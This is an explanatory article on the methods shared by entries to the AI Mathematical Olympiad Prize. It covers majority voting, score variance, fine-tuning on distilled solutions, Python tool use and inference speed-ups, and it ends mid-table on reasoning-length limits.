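# Methods shared by entries to the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize: code execution, majority voting and inference scaling

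## The competition's rules and how much one score can show

The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize is a 10-million-dollar fund for AI models that can reason mathematically. The trading firm XTX Markets founded it to produce a publicly shared model that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship for secondary-school students. Since 2024 the organisers have held three contests towards that goal, called the Progress Prizes, on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. The first drew 1,161 teams, according to PR Newswire's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* (2024). The third drew more than 4,000 teams and paid out over 2.5 million dollars, according to *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026), an announcement from Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII).

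### What an entry has to do

An entry is a program that receives mathematics problems one at a time and returns a whole number for each. Kaggle runs the program on its own machine, without access to outside services, and compares each number with the right answer. A first-round participant's notes, *02 Data Understanding*, include a typical sample problem. A function f on the positive whole numbers satisfies f(f(f(n))) = 8n − 7 and f(2n) = 2f(n) + 1 for every n, and the task is to find f(100). The rule f(n) = 2n − 1 fits both conditions, so the answer is 199. An entry earns the point for 199 whether the model proved that rule, guessed it from small cases, or made two mistakes that cancelled out.

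Mathematicians do not usually mark on the final answer alone. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who advises the prize, wrote in a thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024) that a bare answer to a proof question may deserve no marks. He considers AIMO problems different because even reaching the right answer is supposed to be hard. The third round allowed 100,000 possible answers per problem, so random guesses on all 50 problems would earn 0.0005 points on average.

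Each round has a public set and a private set, each with 50 problems. Entrants can't see the problems in either set, only their score on the public set while the round is open. The private set decides the ranking, as AIhub explains for the first round. The third round had 110 problems, 50 in each hidden set and ten reference examples, according to *SOTAのさらに先へ* (Yoshihara, 2026), a talk on the entry by a team at the Japanese company Sakana AI. All the problems were new, so no model could have been trained on them.

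The main restriction on models is that they must be open. To collect a prize, a team must publish its code, methodology, data and model parameters, according to XTX Markets' *The Progress Prize*, the official page for the first round. Entrants therefore start from models whose parameters anyone can download, and the Kaggle machine's memory limits how large those models can be. In *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund*, forum member Deleted User 968128 (2025) put the third-round limit at roughly the size of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with about 117 billion parameters.

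The competition also offers a much larger prize than those for the top places. In the first round, winning it required a score of at least 47 out of 50 on both the public and the private set. If nobody wins the prize, the money rolls over. By the third round it was about $1.59 million, compared with $270,000 for first place.

The second round opened in October 2024 and, according to CLIST's *Standings AI Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), closed on 1 April 2025. The chipmaker NVIDIA won it. According to NVIDIA's *Math Test?*, entries had five hours on four of the company's L4 graphics processors (GPUs).

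| | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1 April to 27 June 2024 | October 2024 to 1 April 2025 | Late 2025 to spring 2026 |
| Difficulty | Intermediate high-school contests (the American AMC 12 and AIME) | National olympiads | National olympiads to IMO |
| Answers | 0 to 999 | 0 to 999 | 0 to 99,999 |
| Models | Openly available | Openly available | Openly available |
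| Hardware | One P100 GPU or two T4 GPUs | Four L4 GPUs | One H100 GPU |
| Time limit | 9 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Average time per problem | 648 seconds | 360 seconds | 360 seconds |
| Private-set result | Numina won with 29/50 | NVIDIA's NemoSkills team won with 34/50 | No team reached 47/50; Sakana AI's team scored 41.5 |

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) lists a score of 46 for the third round beside the winning scores of 29 and 34, but marks it as the top leaderboard score. It dates from April 2026 and comes from the public set, so it is not comparable with the other two. In July, *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* (Nakago, 2026), by an entrant from the Sakana AI team, reported that nobody had reached 47. The scores of 29 and 34 are not a simple measure of progress either, because the problems got harder and the machines got better between rounds.

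The time limit is tight. Five hours is 18,000 seconds, an average of 360 for each of the 50 problems. Nitarach set aside 360 seconds of the total for starting the system and 540 as a margin against slow hardware, which left 17,100 seconds, or 342 per problem. In that time the model has to reason, run any code it writes and choose an answer.

### Attempts, pass@k and maj@k

The leading entries share a procedure. Each team picks a language model that reasons well and often trains it further on worked solutions. The model then attempts each problem several times, writing short Python programs and reading their output. The entry uses a rule to choose one final answer, usually the most common one.

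An *attempt* is one complete try by the model at one problem, ending in an answer. The measure *pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right, and *maj@k* is the share for which the most common answer among k attempts is right. In the invented example below, a model makes five attempts at each of three problems.

| Problem | Right answer | Five attempts | Most common answer |
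|---|---|---|---|
| Function | 199 | 199, 199, 201, 199, 67 | 199 |
| Square | 480 | 24, 480, 24, 20, 24 | 24 |
| Sequence | 320 | 12, 7, 800, 7, 5 | 7 |

At least one attempt is right on the function and square problems, so pass@5 is two thirds. Voting gets only the function problem right, so maj@5 is one third. On the square problem, three attempts agreed on 24 and outvoted the one that found 480, which is a case of *selection loss*. A single attempt chosen at random would be right 4 times in 15, or 27%. Calculating pass@k requires the answer key, which a competing program doesn't have, so Nakago treats pass@k as a theoretical upper bound and maj@k as performance an entry can achieve.

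### Twenty-one runs of one system

The same program can get quite different scores on the same problems. Nitarach submitted one unchanged system 21 times in the third round. It ran gpt-oss-120b with eight parallel attempts per problem, all from the same prompt but with different random seeds, and stopped early once four attempts agreed. Its scores ranged from 34 to 42 out of 50, with a mean of 39.3 and a standard deviation of 1.7.

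Part of the spread in scores arises because the model picks each next piece of text partly at random, so two attempts at one problem can take very different routes. Nitarach attributes another part to shared hardware, since a slower run gets less reasoning done within the time limit.

If outcomes are independent, a problem that the system solves with probability p adds p(1 − p), at most one quarter, to the variance of the total score. The observed variance is 1.7², or about 2.9. So the results on at least a dozen of the 50 problems must have been uncertain from one run to the next, and on more than a dozen unless the probability of solving each was close to one half.

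Comparisons between methods are noisier than single scores, because the difference between two single runs of this system has a standard deviation of 1.7 × √2, or about 2.4 points. A two-point gain after changing one setting and rerunning the system once would therefore not be unusual, even if the change had no effect.

Nitarach ran about two dozen experiments with gpt-oss-120b. The best score, 41, came from a prompt that told the model to start with code. The same configuration then scored 38 and 34. Its mean over the three runs was 37.7, below the unchanged system's mean.

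Larger effects are still detectable despite the variation between runs. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, in the same system with the same number of attempts, scored 35, 28 and 30. These scores vary even more than the larger model's, and one comes from another entrant's notebook. Still, their average of 31 is eight points below the larger model's 39.3, and the best of them is only slightly above the lowest of the larger model's 21 runs.

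The variation described so far is between repeated runs on one set of problems. Scores also depend on which problems are chosen, because some sets happen to suit a system better than others. If the private problems were drawn at random from the same pool, the score of a system that solves 79% of them on average would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 points, with both kinds of luck included. Two entries ranked on the same private set share some of the luck in the choice of problems, so their scores are easier to compare than one entry's public score and another's private score, which share none of it.

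### Why a lucky entry can win

Entrants submit more than once. Nitarach used 42 submissions and estimated that each run of the unchanged system had a 5.6% chance of scoring at least 42 points. Over 42 runs, the chance of at least one such score is 1 − 0.944⁴², or about 91%. Reporting only the best run would therefore very likely make a 39-point system look like one that scores 42 or more. Nitarach compares each submission to a lottery ticket and concludes that an entrant does better to resubmit a sound system than to keep rewriting its prompts.

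The highest of many public scores should then drop on the private set, and Sakana AI's result fits this. The model that the team finally submitted scored 41.5 on the private set, after a public peak of 43 according to Yoshihara. One such drop proves little, and private results can also be better than public ones suggest. In the second round, NVIDIA's team saw no improvement on the public problems in the final days but then came first on the private ones.

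Nakago also argues that, under these rules, an erratic entry can have a better chance of winning a prize than a steady one with a higher average. The problems arrive in random order and the program has to deal with each before it sees the next, so it must decide how long to spend on one problem without knowing what is to come. In a lucky run, easy problems take a few quick attempts, middling ones get the time they need, and the right answer to a very hard one happens to come up early. Aggressive time management makes both lucky and bad runs more likely, which lowers the mean score and raises the variance. According to Nakago, the best-scoring notebook shared publicly during the round had high variance of this kind. Nakago estimates that if 200 participants submitted a high-variance system, about four would reach 45.

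A system with a higher average score can still be unlikely to come first if many of its competitors are more erratic. Suppose, using made-up figures, that an erratic system averages 39 with a standard deviation of 3, and a steady one averages 41 with a standard deviation of 1.5. A score of 45 is two standard deviations above the erratic system's mean, so it would score at least 45 about 2.3% of the time, and four or five of 200 such entries would do so on average. The same score is 2.7 standard deviations above the steady system's mean, and on average fewer than one of 200 steady entries would reach it.

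The organisers reduced this effect in the third round. Yoshihara says that Kaggle ran each submission twice and averaged the two scores. The team's score of 41.5 supports this, since a single run on 50 problems cannot produce a half point. Averaging two runs cuts the standard deviation by about 30%, but erratic entries still have an advantage. With the made-up figures, about two of 200 erratic entries would be expected to average 44 or more, compared with 0.5 of 200 steady entries.

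It is harder to say how far luck decided the third round. Nakago points to a large reshuffle between the public and final rankings, as one would expect if luck mattered a great deal. But the reshuffle does not show that the winners had lower averages than the teams they beat. Testing that would require running the winning entries many times. Nakago was also on the Sakana AI team, which had taken the opposite approach, putting simplicity and stable execution first and keeping a 30-minute safety margin. Nakago's proposed remedies seem sound in any case. The organizers would let programs see all the problems from the start, and perhaps accept several answers with a stated confidence in each, though the second change would make the scoring harder to understand.

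For most techniques that entrants describe, the evidence is one or two scores on the public set. A difference of one or two points between single runs shows very little about which method is better. At the noise level Nitarach measured, putting a one-point difference two standard errors from zero would take about 23 runs of each system, or 46 in total. Nitarach had 42 runs for the whole round.

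## Training a model on generated solutions

A team can enter a downloaded model as it is or train it further first. The usual method is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). The team gives the model example solutions and adjusts its parameters so that it rates each next token (a word or piece of a word) in those solutions as more likely. One pass through the examples is an *epoch*. Writing solutions by hand is expensive, so a stronger model usually does it. The procedure has six steps:

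1. Collect problems with known answers from past contests and forums.
2. Remove problems that also appear in the tests used to measure progress.
3. Have a stronger model write several solutions to each problem.
4. Keep the solutions that end in the right answer.
5. Fine-tune the entrant's model on them.
6. Measure the result on problems too recent to be in anyone's training data.

Step 4 checks only the final answer, so it keeps solutions that reach the correct answer through bad reasoning. It also drops every problem the stronger model never solves, and these tend to be the hardest.

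### Numina: text first, then Python

Numina, a collective that builds open models and datasets for mathematics, won the first round with a model of 7 billion parameters. According to Hugging Face's *How NuminaMath Won the 1st AIMO Progress Prize*, the team started from DeepSeekMath-Base 7B, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on a large amount of mathematics, and fine-tuned it in two stages.

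The first stage used several hundred thousand problems with written solutions, ranging from Chinese school exercises to international olympiad problems. Most came from PDFs of exam papers and from forums. The team extracted the text, translated it into English and rewrote each solution as step-by-step reasoning with a clearly marked answer. Numina later released a version with more than 860,000 problems. With training on text alone, the best public score was only 8 out of 50, using a vote over 32 attempts.

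Another entrant's notebook prompted the team to try Python. A model trained on an existing dataset, in which each solution contains a single program, scored 16. The team thought hard problems needed more than one program, with the model using the result of one to write the next. For the second stage, it picked about 60,000 problems with numerical answers and had OpenAI's GPT-4 solve them in alternating passages of reasoning and Python. It discarded solutions with wrong answers and repeated the process three times. Both stages together took ten hours on eight H100 GPUs.

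The model card from Numina gives results after each stage:

| Test | After text solutions | After solutions with Python |
|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023, one attempt | 11/40 | 20/40 |
| AMC 2023, vote over 64 attempts | 18/40 | 31/40 |
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 0/30 | 5/30 |
| AIME 2024, vote over 64 attempts | 1/30 | 10/30 |

These gains reflect both the training and access to Python. A fairer comparison is with DeepSeek's own reinforcement-trained 7B model, which could also run code. It solved 58.8% of MATH, a large set of competition problems, while Numina's model solved 68.2%.

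With two submissions a day and 50 public problems, the team could easily have chosen a model that happened to suit those 50, so it built four validation sets. Two resembled the contest: 83 problems from the 2022 and 2023 AMC 12 and 90 from the AIME of 2022 to 2024. The team chose recent years to lower the chance that the base model had seen the problems. The other two sets held 754 and 721 of the harder MATH problems with whole-number answers. These resembled the contest less but gave much less noisy scores. For a model that solves 62% of problems, the choice of problems alone gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points with 83 problems and under 2 with 754. The team also repeated its runs on the two contest-like sets with five to ten random seeds.

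Other kinds of training helped less. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers instead of having it copy solutions, did not significantly improve results. A related method that trains on the model's own right and wrong attempts added a few percentage points in internal tests, but the team ran out of time to apply it to the final model. Larger base models ran slowly on Kaggle's machines and performed no better.

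### NemoSkills: copying long chains of thought

By the second round, entrants could download models that wrote far longer solutions. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, write thousands of tokens on a problem, checking intermediate results and switching approaches. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA's NemoSkills team used both models to write training data. Training a smaller model on a larger one's output in this way is a form of *distillation*.

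A language model writes one token at a time and can't delete anything. Textbook-style solutions contain only correct steps, so a model trained on them has few examples of how to recover from a wrong one, and its own mistakes tend to carry through to the answer. Long chains of thought provide such examples, since they include wrong steps, the checks that exposed them and the new attempts that followed. They also let the model do more computation on each problem, because every extra token takes another pass through the network.

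The team took its problems from Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), a forum for contest mathematics, and left out the middle-school section. A language model extracted 580,000 problems from 620,000 discussions. The team dropped multiple-choice, yes-or-no and invalid questions, turned proof problems into questions with an answer, and removed about 10,000 problems that closely resembled benchmark questions. That left 540,000 problems. R1 and QwQ-32B generated up to 32 solutions to each, for a total of 5.2 million. Of these, 3.2 million passed the answer check.

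That check was less reliable for 350,000 of the problems, including all the converted proofs, because the team had no answer from the forum and treated the models' most common answer as correct. When that answer was wrong, the filter kept the solutions that reached it and discarded any correct ones.

NVIDIA trained models of four sizes on this data, which it released as OpenMathReasoning, together with 1.7 million solutions that use Python and a smaller set for choosing between solutions. DeepSeek had already distilled R1 into models of the same sizes, also from Alibaba's Qwen family. This table compares their accuracy per attempt, without Python:

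| Parameters | AIME 2024: DeepSeek's | AIME 2024: NVIDIA's | AIME 2025: DeepSeek's | AIME 2025: NVIDIA's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 26.8% | 61.6% | 21.4% | 49.5% |
| 7 billion | 54.4% | 74.8% | 38.6% | 61.2% |
| 14 billion | 65.8% | 76.3% | 48.4% | 63.0% |
| 32 billion | 66.9% | 76.5% | 51.8% | 62.5% |

R1 itself scored 79.1% and 64.3%, so the two largest students came within three points of the model that wrote most of their solutions. The smallest student gained the most. Both sets of models had trained on long chains of thought, so the table shows the benefit of NVIDIA's larger dataset, not of long chains themselves.

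Comparing 7-billion-parameter models across rounds gives a rough idea of what long chains changed. Numina's model, after training on ordinary text solutions, solved none of the 30 AIME 2024 problems with one attempt at each, and one by majority vote over 64 attempts. NVIDIA's model, also without code, solved 74.8% per attempt, and 61.2% on the newer AIME 2025, which is less likely to have leaked into training data. Some of that difference comes from a better base model and several times as many examples, but ordinary solutions seem very unlikely to close such a large gap. Getting a model to write long chains may not take much data, since Moshkov and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 1,000 examples were enough.

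The model that won on Kaggle was an earlier 14-billion-parameter version that is not in the table. The team trained it for eight epochs on 2.2 million of R1's solutions, then briefly on 15,000 solutions that used Python. The team then blended the parameters from before and after the Python training, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. On the team's test set of 256 recent contest problems, a vote over 16 attempts got 62.9% right before the Python training, 66.8% after it and 69.1% after the blending.

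On AIME 2025 the winning model scored 57.9% per attempt, less than even the later 7-billion-parameter model. But the team could not get a high score when it submitted its better, later models. Moshkov and colleagues suggest several reasons. With one submission a day, the scores were noisy. The newer models wrote about 10% more tokens, which took more time on Kaggle but did not matter in local tests with a fixed token limit. Smaller models may also fail on a few very hard problems, which an average score can hide.

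### Fine-tuning a model that is already strong

Solutions that help a weak model can make a stronger one worse. In *Nemotron-Math*, Du, Toshniwal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a newer Alibaba model that already reasoned at length, on solutions to the same 50,000 AoPS problems. One version trained on 264,000 solutions from an updated R1, and the other on as many from gpt-oss-120b. Training on R1's solutions lowered the model's AIME 2025 score from 71.7% to 59.4% per attempt, while training on gpt-oss-120b's raised it to 77.1%. The full Nemotron-Math dataset, with 7.5 million gpt-oss-120b solutions to 347,000 problems, raised the score to 84.8%.

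In the third round, Sakana AI's team set out to improve gpt-oss-120b itself, and named its model and dataset FishMath. Because gpt-oss-120b already scored about 98% on AIME 2025, the team first needed a harder test. Yoshihara describes how it assembled one from 285 problems with whole-number answers. They include problems from recent contests, Japanese olympiad problems that English training data was unlikely to contain, and 31 problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed every time at its lower effort settings. Including those 31 may slightly favour the trained model, because they were chosen for the original model's particular weaknesses.

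The team took hard training problems from Nemotron-Math and another public collection, and removed any that also appeared in its test. Leading Chinese open models, including Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-5, wrote four solutions to each problem. The team kept the 22,287 solutions that finished properly with the right answer. These solutions average about 30,000 tokens, and roughly a quarter use Python.

| Model, with Python | pass@1 | maj@8 | pass@16 | Problems solved at least once |
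|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b as released | 72.6% | 77.9% | 92.3% | 263 |
| After 2 epochs of SFT | 68.6% | 75.9% | 87.0% | 248 |
| After 5 epochs | 70.9% | 76.9% | 88.8% | 253 |
| After 10 epochs | 73.4% | 78.6% | 90.9% | 259 |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.6% | 78.8% | 90.2% | 257 |

A team that stopped after two or five epochs would have concluded that the data was useless. Sakana AI's team had a reason to continue. *A Practical Two-Stage Recipe for Mathematical LLMs* (Yoshihara, Yamaguchi and Inoue, 2025) had already reported that as many as ten epochs were crucial. Yoshihara attributes the later recovery to repeated training on a small, carefully chosen set of hard solutions.

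The early drop is clearly real, but the final gain may be noise. With 16 attempts at each of 285 problems, the rise in pass@1 from 72.6% to 73.4% comes to 35 more right answers out of 4,560. Sampling noise alone gives this 0.8-percentage-point gain a standard error of up to 0.9 percentage points. The standard error is probably somewhat smaller, because the model gets some problems right or wrong nearly every time, but it would still be close to the size of the gain. In a 50-problem contest, the improvement in maj@8 would add about 0.4 points to the score, well within the variation between runs.

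### More reliable on fewer problems

Training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it solves. Suppose a model solves one problem in 9 of 16 attempts and a harder one in 1 of 16. After training, it solves the first in 14 attempts and the second in none. Its average accuracy has risen from 31% to 44%, but it now solves only one of the two problems. Training has made its attempts more alike, which helps on problems where its usual approach works but removes the unusual attempts that occasionally solve harder ones.

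This does little harm to an entry that submits the most common answer, since a right answer that appears once in 16 attempts rarely wins the vote. It would matter more to an entry that could recognise a lone right answer. Yoshihara similarly interprets the results as showing that SFT made the model's average attempt and its votes more reliable without widening the range of problems it could solve. Taken alone, the drop from 263 problems to 259 is small enough to be chance, but all four trained versions solved fewer problems than the original.

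Reinforcement learning gave almost the same result. The team used *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model makes 16 attempts at a problem, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 fail, they score the same and the model learns nothing from them, so the method mostly reinforces solutions that the model can already find. The team started with 60,360 problems and kept 13,358, leaving out those that gpt-oss-120b solved in 12 or more of 16 attempts.

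The reinforcement-trained model scored 44 on the public set, one point more than the SFT model. The team still submitted the SFT model, because the reinforcement-trained one took longer to write its solutions. It would have had to run at a lower temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, to finish in time with a safety margin. GRPO had made solutions much shorter without losing accuracy in the 2025 recipe, so its effect on length evidently depends on the model and the set-up.

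Weaker models can improve both per attempt and over several attempts, because they fail most problems to begin with and have few correct answers to lose. In *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 4.2% of 60 AIME problems per attempt and 13.3% within four attempts. These rates rose to 10.8% and 21.7% after GRPO, then to 12.9% and 31.7% after further training with another method. The original model may have been able to solve some of the additional problems if given more than four attempts.

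Nitarach did no training, but the contest scores don't isolate the effect of training, because the untrained model's mean of 39.3 and FishMath's 41.5 come from different sets of problems and the two entries ran the model differently. The scores are close, which is consistent with the small gains on the 285 problems. Training also had little room to expand the set of problems the model could solve. According to figures from the organisers that Nitarach cites, gpt-oss-120b as released solved about 49 of the 50 private problems at least once in 100 attempts.

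### Leaked tests and a shortage of hard problems

Old contest problems are poor tests because they are often in the training data. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) uses 135 AIME problems from 2022 to 2026, and 53 of them overlapped with a single training set, DAPO. Removing those and two that were in the validation data left only six of the 60 problems from 2022 and 2023. Numina's AIME validation set covers three years, including those two. Problems from 2022 and 2023 were a reasonable choice in 2024, but a team that trained on DAPO and tested on them would largely be measuring memorization.

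Even a clean test can't be used to rank models that all get full marks. Du and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter model both scored 100% on AIME 2024 and 2025 with Python and a vote over 16 attempts. A strong result on one contest also may not carry over to another. Nitarach notes that the developers of Nemotron-Cascade-2-30B-A3B claimed gold-medal performance at the 2025 IMO, but in the organisers' tests the model did worse than gpt-oss-120b on both AIMO sets, however many attempts it had.

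The supply of useful training problems also shrinks as models improve. Du and colleagues removed problems that gpt-oss-120b usually solved at its lowest effort setting, which cut their AoPS collection from 175,000 to 85,000 and a larger collection, taken from mathematics question sites, from 651,000 to 262,000. The answer check also removes problems the stronger model can't solve, leaving only those between the two models' abilities. That range was wide for a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning from R1, but few open models are much better than gpt-oss-120b at olympiad problems. Nakago found models of around 20 billion parameters easy to improve and those above 100 billion "very" difficult with the datasets available to researchers. In Nakago's view, generating new problems doesn't easily solve this, because someone still has to establish the right answers.

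## Generating attempts with Python under a time limit

Most of the leading entries, whether or not the team trained its model further, let the model pause partway through an attempt to run Python. Entrants call this *tool-integrated reasoning* (TIR). Numina's first-round winner did this with a simple loop, and later entries work in much the same way.

### Numina's loop

According to Hugging Face, the program handles each problem as follows:

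1. Copy the problem N times, to start N attempts in parallel.
2. Let the model write each attempt until it completes a block of Python.
3. Run the block and append the output to the attempt, or the error message if the code crashed.
4. Let the model continue from there, for up to M rounds of writing and running code.
5. Discard attempts that produce nothing usable, such as an unfinished block of code.
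6. Collect the remaining answers and take a majority vote.

The winning entry used N = 48 and M = 4. Raising either number did not improve results, so the team chose values that fitted safely within the time limit.

A short problem shows the loop at work. The task is to add up all whole numbers b above 9 for which b + 7 divides 9b + 7. NVIDIA's *How to Achieve 4x Faster Inference for Math Problem Solving* includes a solution by the second-round winners' model, which tests every b from 10 to 9,999. This is a shorter version of the same search:

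```python
found = [b for b in range(10, 10000) if (9*b + 7) % (b + 7) == 0]
print(found, sum(found))
```

The program runs the code and appends the output, `[21, 49] 70`. The model reads it and gives 70 as its answer.

In Numina's loop, 48 attempts at this problem would run in parallel. If the code in one attempt contained a misspelled variable name, the loop would return the error message to the model, which could correct the code in the next round. Another attempt might search only as far as 40, find 21 and wrongly give it as the answer. The vote would still give 70 as long as more attempts searched far enough than stopped too early.

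The search stops at an arbitrary limit of 9,999, so it does not rule out a larger solution, but algebra does. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, the number b + 7 must divide 56. The only divisors of 56 above 16 are 28 and 56, which give b = 21 and b = 49.

### Where code helps and where it misleads

Running Python avoids the slips that language models make in long calculations. It also makes it practical to check every case, which few people would attempt by hand. In one of the second round's published sample problems, three airlines fly from an island every 100, 120 and 150 days respectively. The problem asks for the longest run of flight-free days that must occur, however the airlines time their flights. The combined schedule repeats every 600 days. With the first airline's departures fixed, the other two can be arranged in 120 × 150 = 18,000 ways. A program can try them all in seconds, which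 amounts to a proof that the answer is 79.

Small cases are less reliable. If every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, the lines divide the disc into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points. A model that counted these cases with code might guess that the number doubles each time and answer 2,048 for 12 points. The right answer is 562, and the doubling already fails at six points, which give at most 31 regions. Nitarach used a prompt in all eight attempts that told gpt-oss-120b to start from small cases. That run scored 37, against a mean of 39.3 for the ordinary prompt, but one run is too little to show that the prompt did harm.

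Some searches are also too large to finish in time. A set of 40 objects has about 1.1 trillion subsets, and checking ten million a second would take 30 hours. Entries therefore have to cut off slow code, and the model has to find a faster method with only a timeout message as feedback.

### Teaching long-reasoning models to use code

At the start of the second round, running code was not enough to make up for weak reasoning. *Towards a More Efficient Reasoning LLM* (Yoshihara, 2025) gives approximate public scores for the open models of the time. Numina's winning model solved about 2 of the 50 new problems. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a much larger model, solved about 5 without Python and 8 with it. After long-reasoning models came out, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved about 27 with no further training.

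The strongest of these models reasoned almost entirely in text. NVIDIA's NemoSkills team tried to get R1 and QwQ-32B to use Python through direct instructions and worked examples, but neither approach worked. Moshkov and colleagues suggest that the models could not depart from one style of solution because they had been trained so heavily on it and so little on following instructions.

The team got around this with LIMO-Qwen-32B, an instruction-following model that other researchers had fine-tuned on a small number of long solutions. It could reason at length and still follow instructions. When the team asked it to use Python for complex calculations, it wrote at least one block of code for about half of the problems.

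Most of that code was of little use, often only confirming a calculation that the model had already done in text. The team started with 1.2 million solutions and kept those with the right answer and no more than two blocks of code. Another language model then judged whether each block produced a new result or only checked an earlier one, and whether a few lines of text could have replaced it. The team kept a solution if at least one block was both new and significant, or if more than half were new and moderately useful. This left 15,000 solutions, just over 1% of the original set.

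Fine-tuning on those 15,000 solutions was enough to teach QwQ-32B to use code. The fine-tuned model then wrote 700,000 solutions, and the team kept the 260,000 that used code and reached the right answer. At this stage the filters for new and significant code made the results worse, so the team dropped them. The team then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the 260,000 solutions and used that model to generate the final set of 1.7 million.

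The team also trained its models to work within a limit on the number of code blocks. Each training problem came with a random limit of one to eight blocks, and a note after each block's output gave the number remaining. The team removed solutions that exceeded the limit.

The model that won on Kaggle used only the first 15,000 of these solutions. The blending that raised its accuracy also made it faster, cutting the average solution length from 15,834 tokens to 12,489 and the average number of code runs from 2.73 to 0.85. On Kaggle, each attempt could run code up to six times, for up to two seconds each, and the model received only the first 200 characters of output.

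### Persistent sessions

By the third round, entrants could start from gpt-oss-120b, a model already able to use Python. Nitarach's system gave it a persistent Jupyter session, which keeps variables and imported libraries from one block of code to the next, so the model could build a large table once and reuse it later in the attempt. The session included libraries for algebra, numerical work and high-precision arithmetic.

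The code ExampleTestcase published in *gpt-oss-120b-aimo3* gives each attempt its own Python session, so one attempt cannot overwrite another's variables. The program interrupts code after eight seconds without output. If the session does not respond within another two seconds, the program restarts it, which erases its stored variables. When code runs but prints nothing, the program reminds the model to use a print command. The instructions for the Python tool follow the wording used in gpt-oss-120b's training.

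### How much Python adds

Sakana AI's team ran gpt-oss-120b on its 285 test problems with and without Python. Yoshihara reports that the model solved 72.6% of them per attempt with Python and 64.7% without it. Python thus added about eight percentage points, roughly ten times the gain from ten epochs of fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model still did better with Python, scoring 73.4% with it and 65.8% without.

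NVIDIA's results from the previous year were more mixed. On 196 problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, using Python raised the final 14-billion-parameter model's score from 52.1% to 58.6% per attempt, and from 60.7% to 70.9% with a vote over 64 attempts. On AIME 2025, the same model scored slightly lower per attempt with Python (61.3%) than without it (63.0%), and its score with the vote was the same in both cases.

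With Python, NVIDIA's 1.5-billion-parameter model failed to finish 40% of its solutions within 32,000 tokens, compared with 2% in text alone. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4% and 1%. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that smaller models use tools less consistently. Even so, majority voting over 64 attempts gave the smallest model a higher score with Python than without it on both AIME contests, because its finished attempts were correct often enough to win the vote.

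### Producing tokens faster

A faster system can make more attempts, or longer ones, in the same time. One way to speed it up is *quantisation*, which stores the model's parameters at lower precision. To write each token, a GPU must read parameters from memory, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. Smaller parameters take less time to read and leave more memory for the *KV cache*, which holds intermediate results for the text so far.

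Numina had to quantise its model partly because Kaggle's old T4 GPUs did not support the 16-bit format in which the team had trained it. Another 16-bit format made the model less accurate, and the 32-bit version did not fit in memory, so the team used 8 bits and accepted a small drop in accuracy.

*Speculative decoding* saves time by having a small draft model guess the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. The large model keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects. This checking rule leaves the large model's output distribution unchanged, so the method should not make answers less accurate. NemoSkills used a version called ReDrafter, which guessed up to three tokens per step. The large model accepted all three in about 65% of steps.

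Moshkov and colleagues measured both techniques on Kaggle's four L4 GPUs. The accuracies below come from votes over 12 attempts, averaged over five runs:

| Configuration | Tokens per second | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 210 | 82.7% | 66.7% |
| 8-bit integers | 315 | 82.7% | 66.7% |
| 4-bit integers | 436 | 72.7% | 60.7% |
| 8-bit floating point (FP8) | 310 | 83.3% | 68.7% |
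| FP8 with ReDrafter | 554 | 81.3% | 71.3% |

Moving to 8 bits made the system about 1.5 times faster, and ReDrafter made it another 1.8 times faster. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so the differences in accuracy among the 16-bit and 8-bit configurations are small. The 4-bit version's accuracy fell by the equivalent of three problems on one contest and almost two on the other.

The speeds appear to be totals across all parallel attempts. If so, the model would generate about 74,000 tokens in 350 seconds at the slowest speed and 194,000 at the fastest. At the winning model's average length, those totals would be enough for about 6 and 15 attempts, respectively.

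NemoSkills also set the temperature to 0, at which a model always picks the most likely next token, so identical prompts should produce identical solutions. In practice the solutions still differed, so there were still different attempts to vote on. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that tiny numerical errors changed a few early tokens and the solutions diverged from there.

Sakana AI's team relied on speculative decoding to finish within the five-hour limit. Its set of 50 timing problems took 342 minutes without it. With EAGLE-3, a speculative decoding method, the run took 226 minutes at a temperature of 0.5 and 253 at 1.0. The higher temperature made the next token harder to guess, so the share of accepted guesses fell from 50% to 37%, and it also made solutions longer. The team chose 1.0 anyway, because accuracy per attempt and by majority vote both peaked there.

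### Shortening the reasoning

Published benchmark scores often allow 32,000 tokens per solution. According to Yoshihara's 2025 talk, the second round's hardware limited entrants to between 8,000 and 16,000 in practice, and many teams underestimated how much this mattered. Yoshihara's own team, which came ninth, published a comparison in its model card, *Kaggle AI Mathematical Olympiad*. It gives accuracy per attempt on AIME 2024 for three versions of the same 14-billion-parameter model:

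| Model | 16,384 tokens | 12,800 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's original | 63.3% | 58.0% | 45.6% |
| Light-R1, fine-tuned by the company Qihoo 360 | 66.8% | 59.2% | 42.4% |
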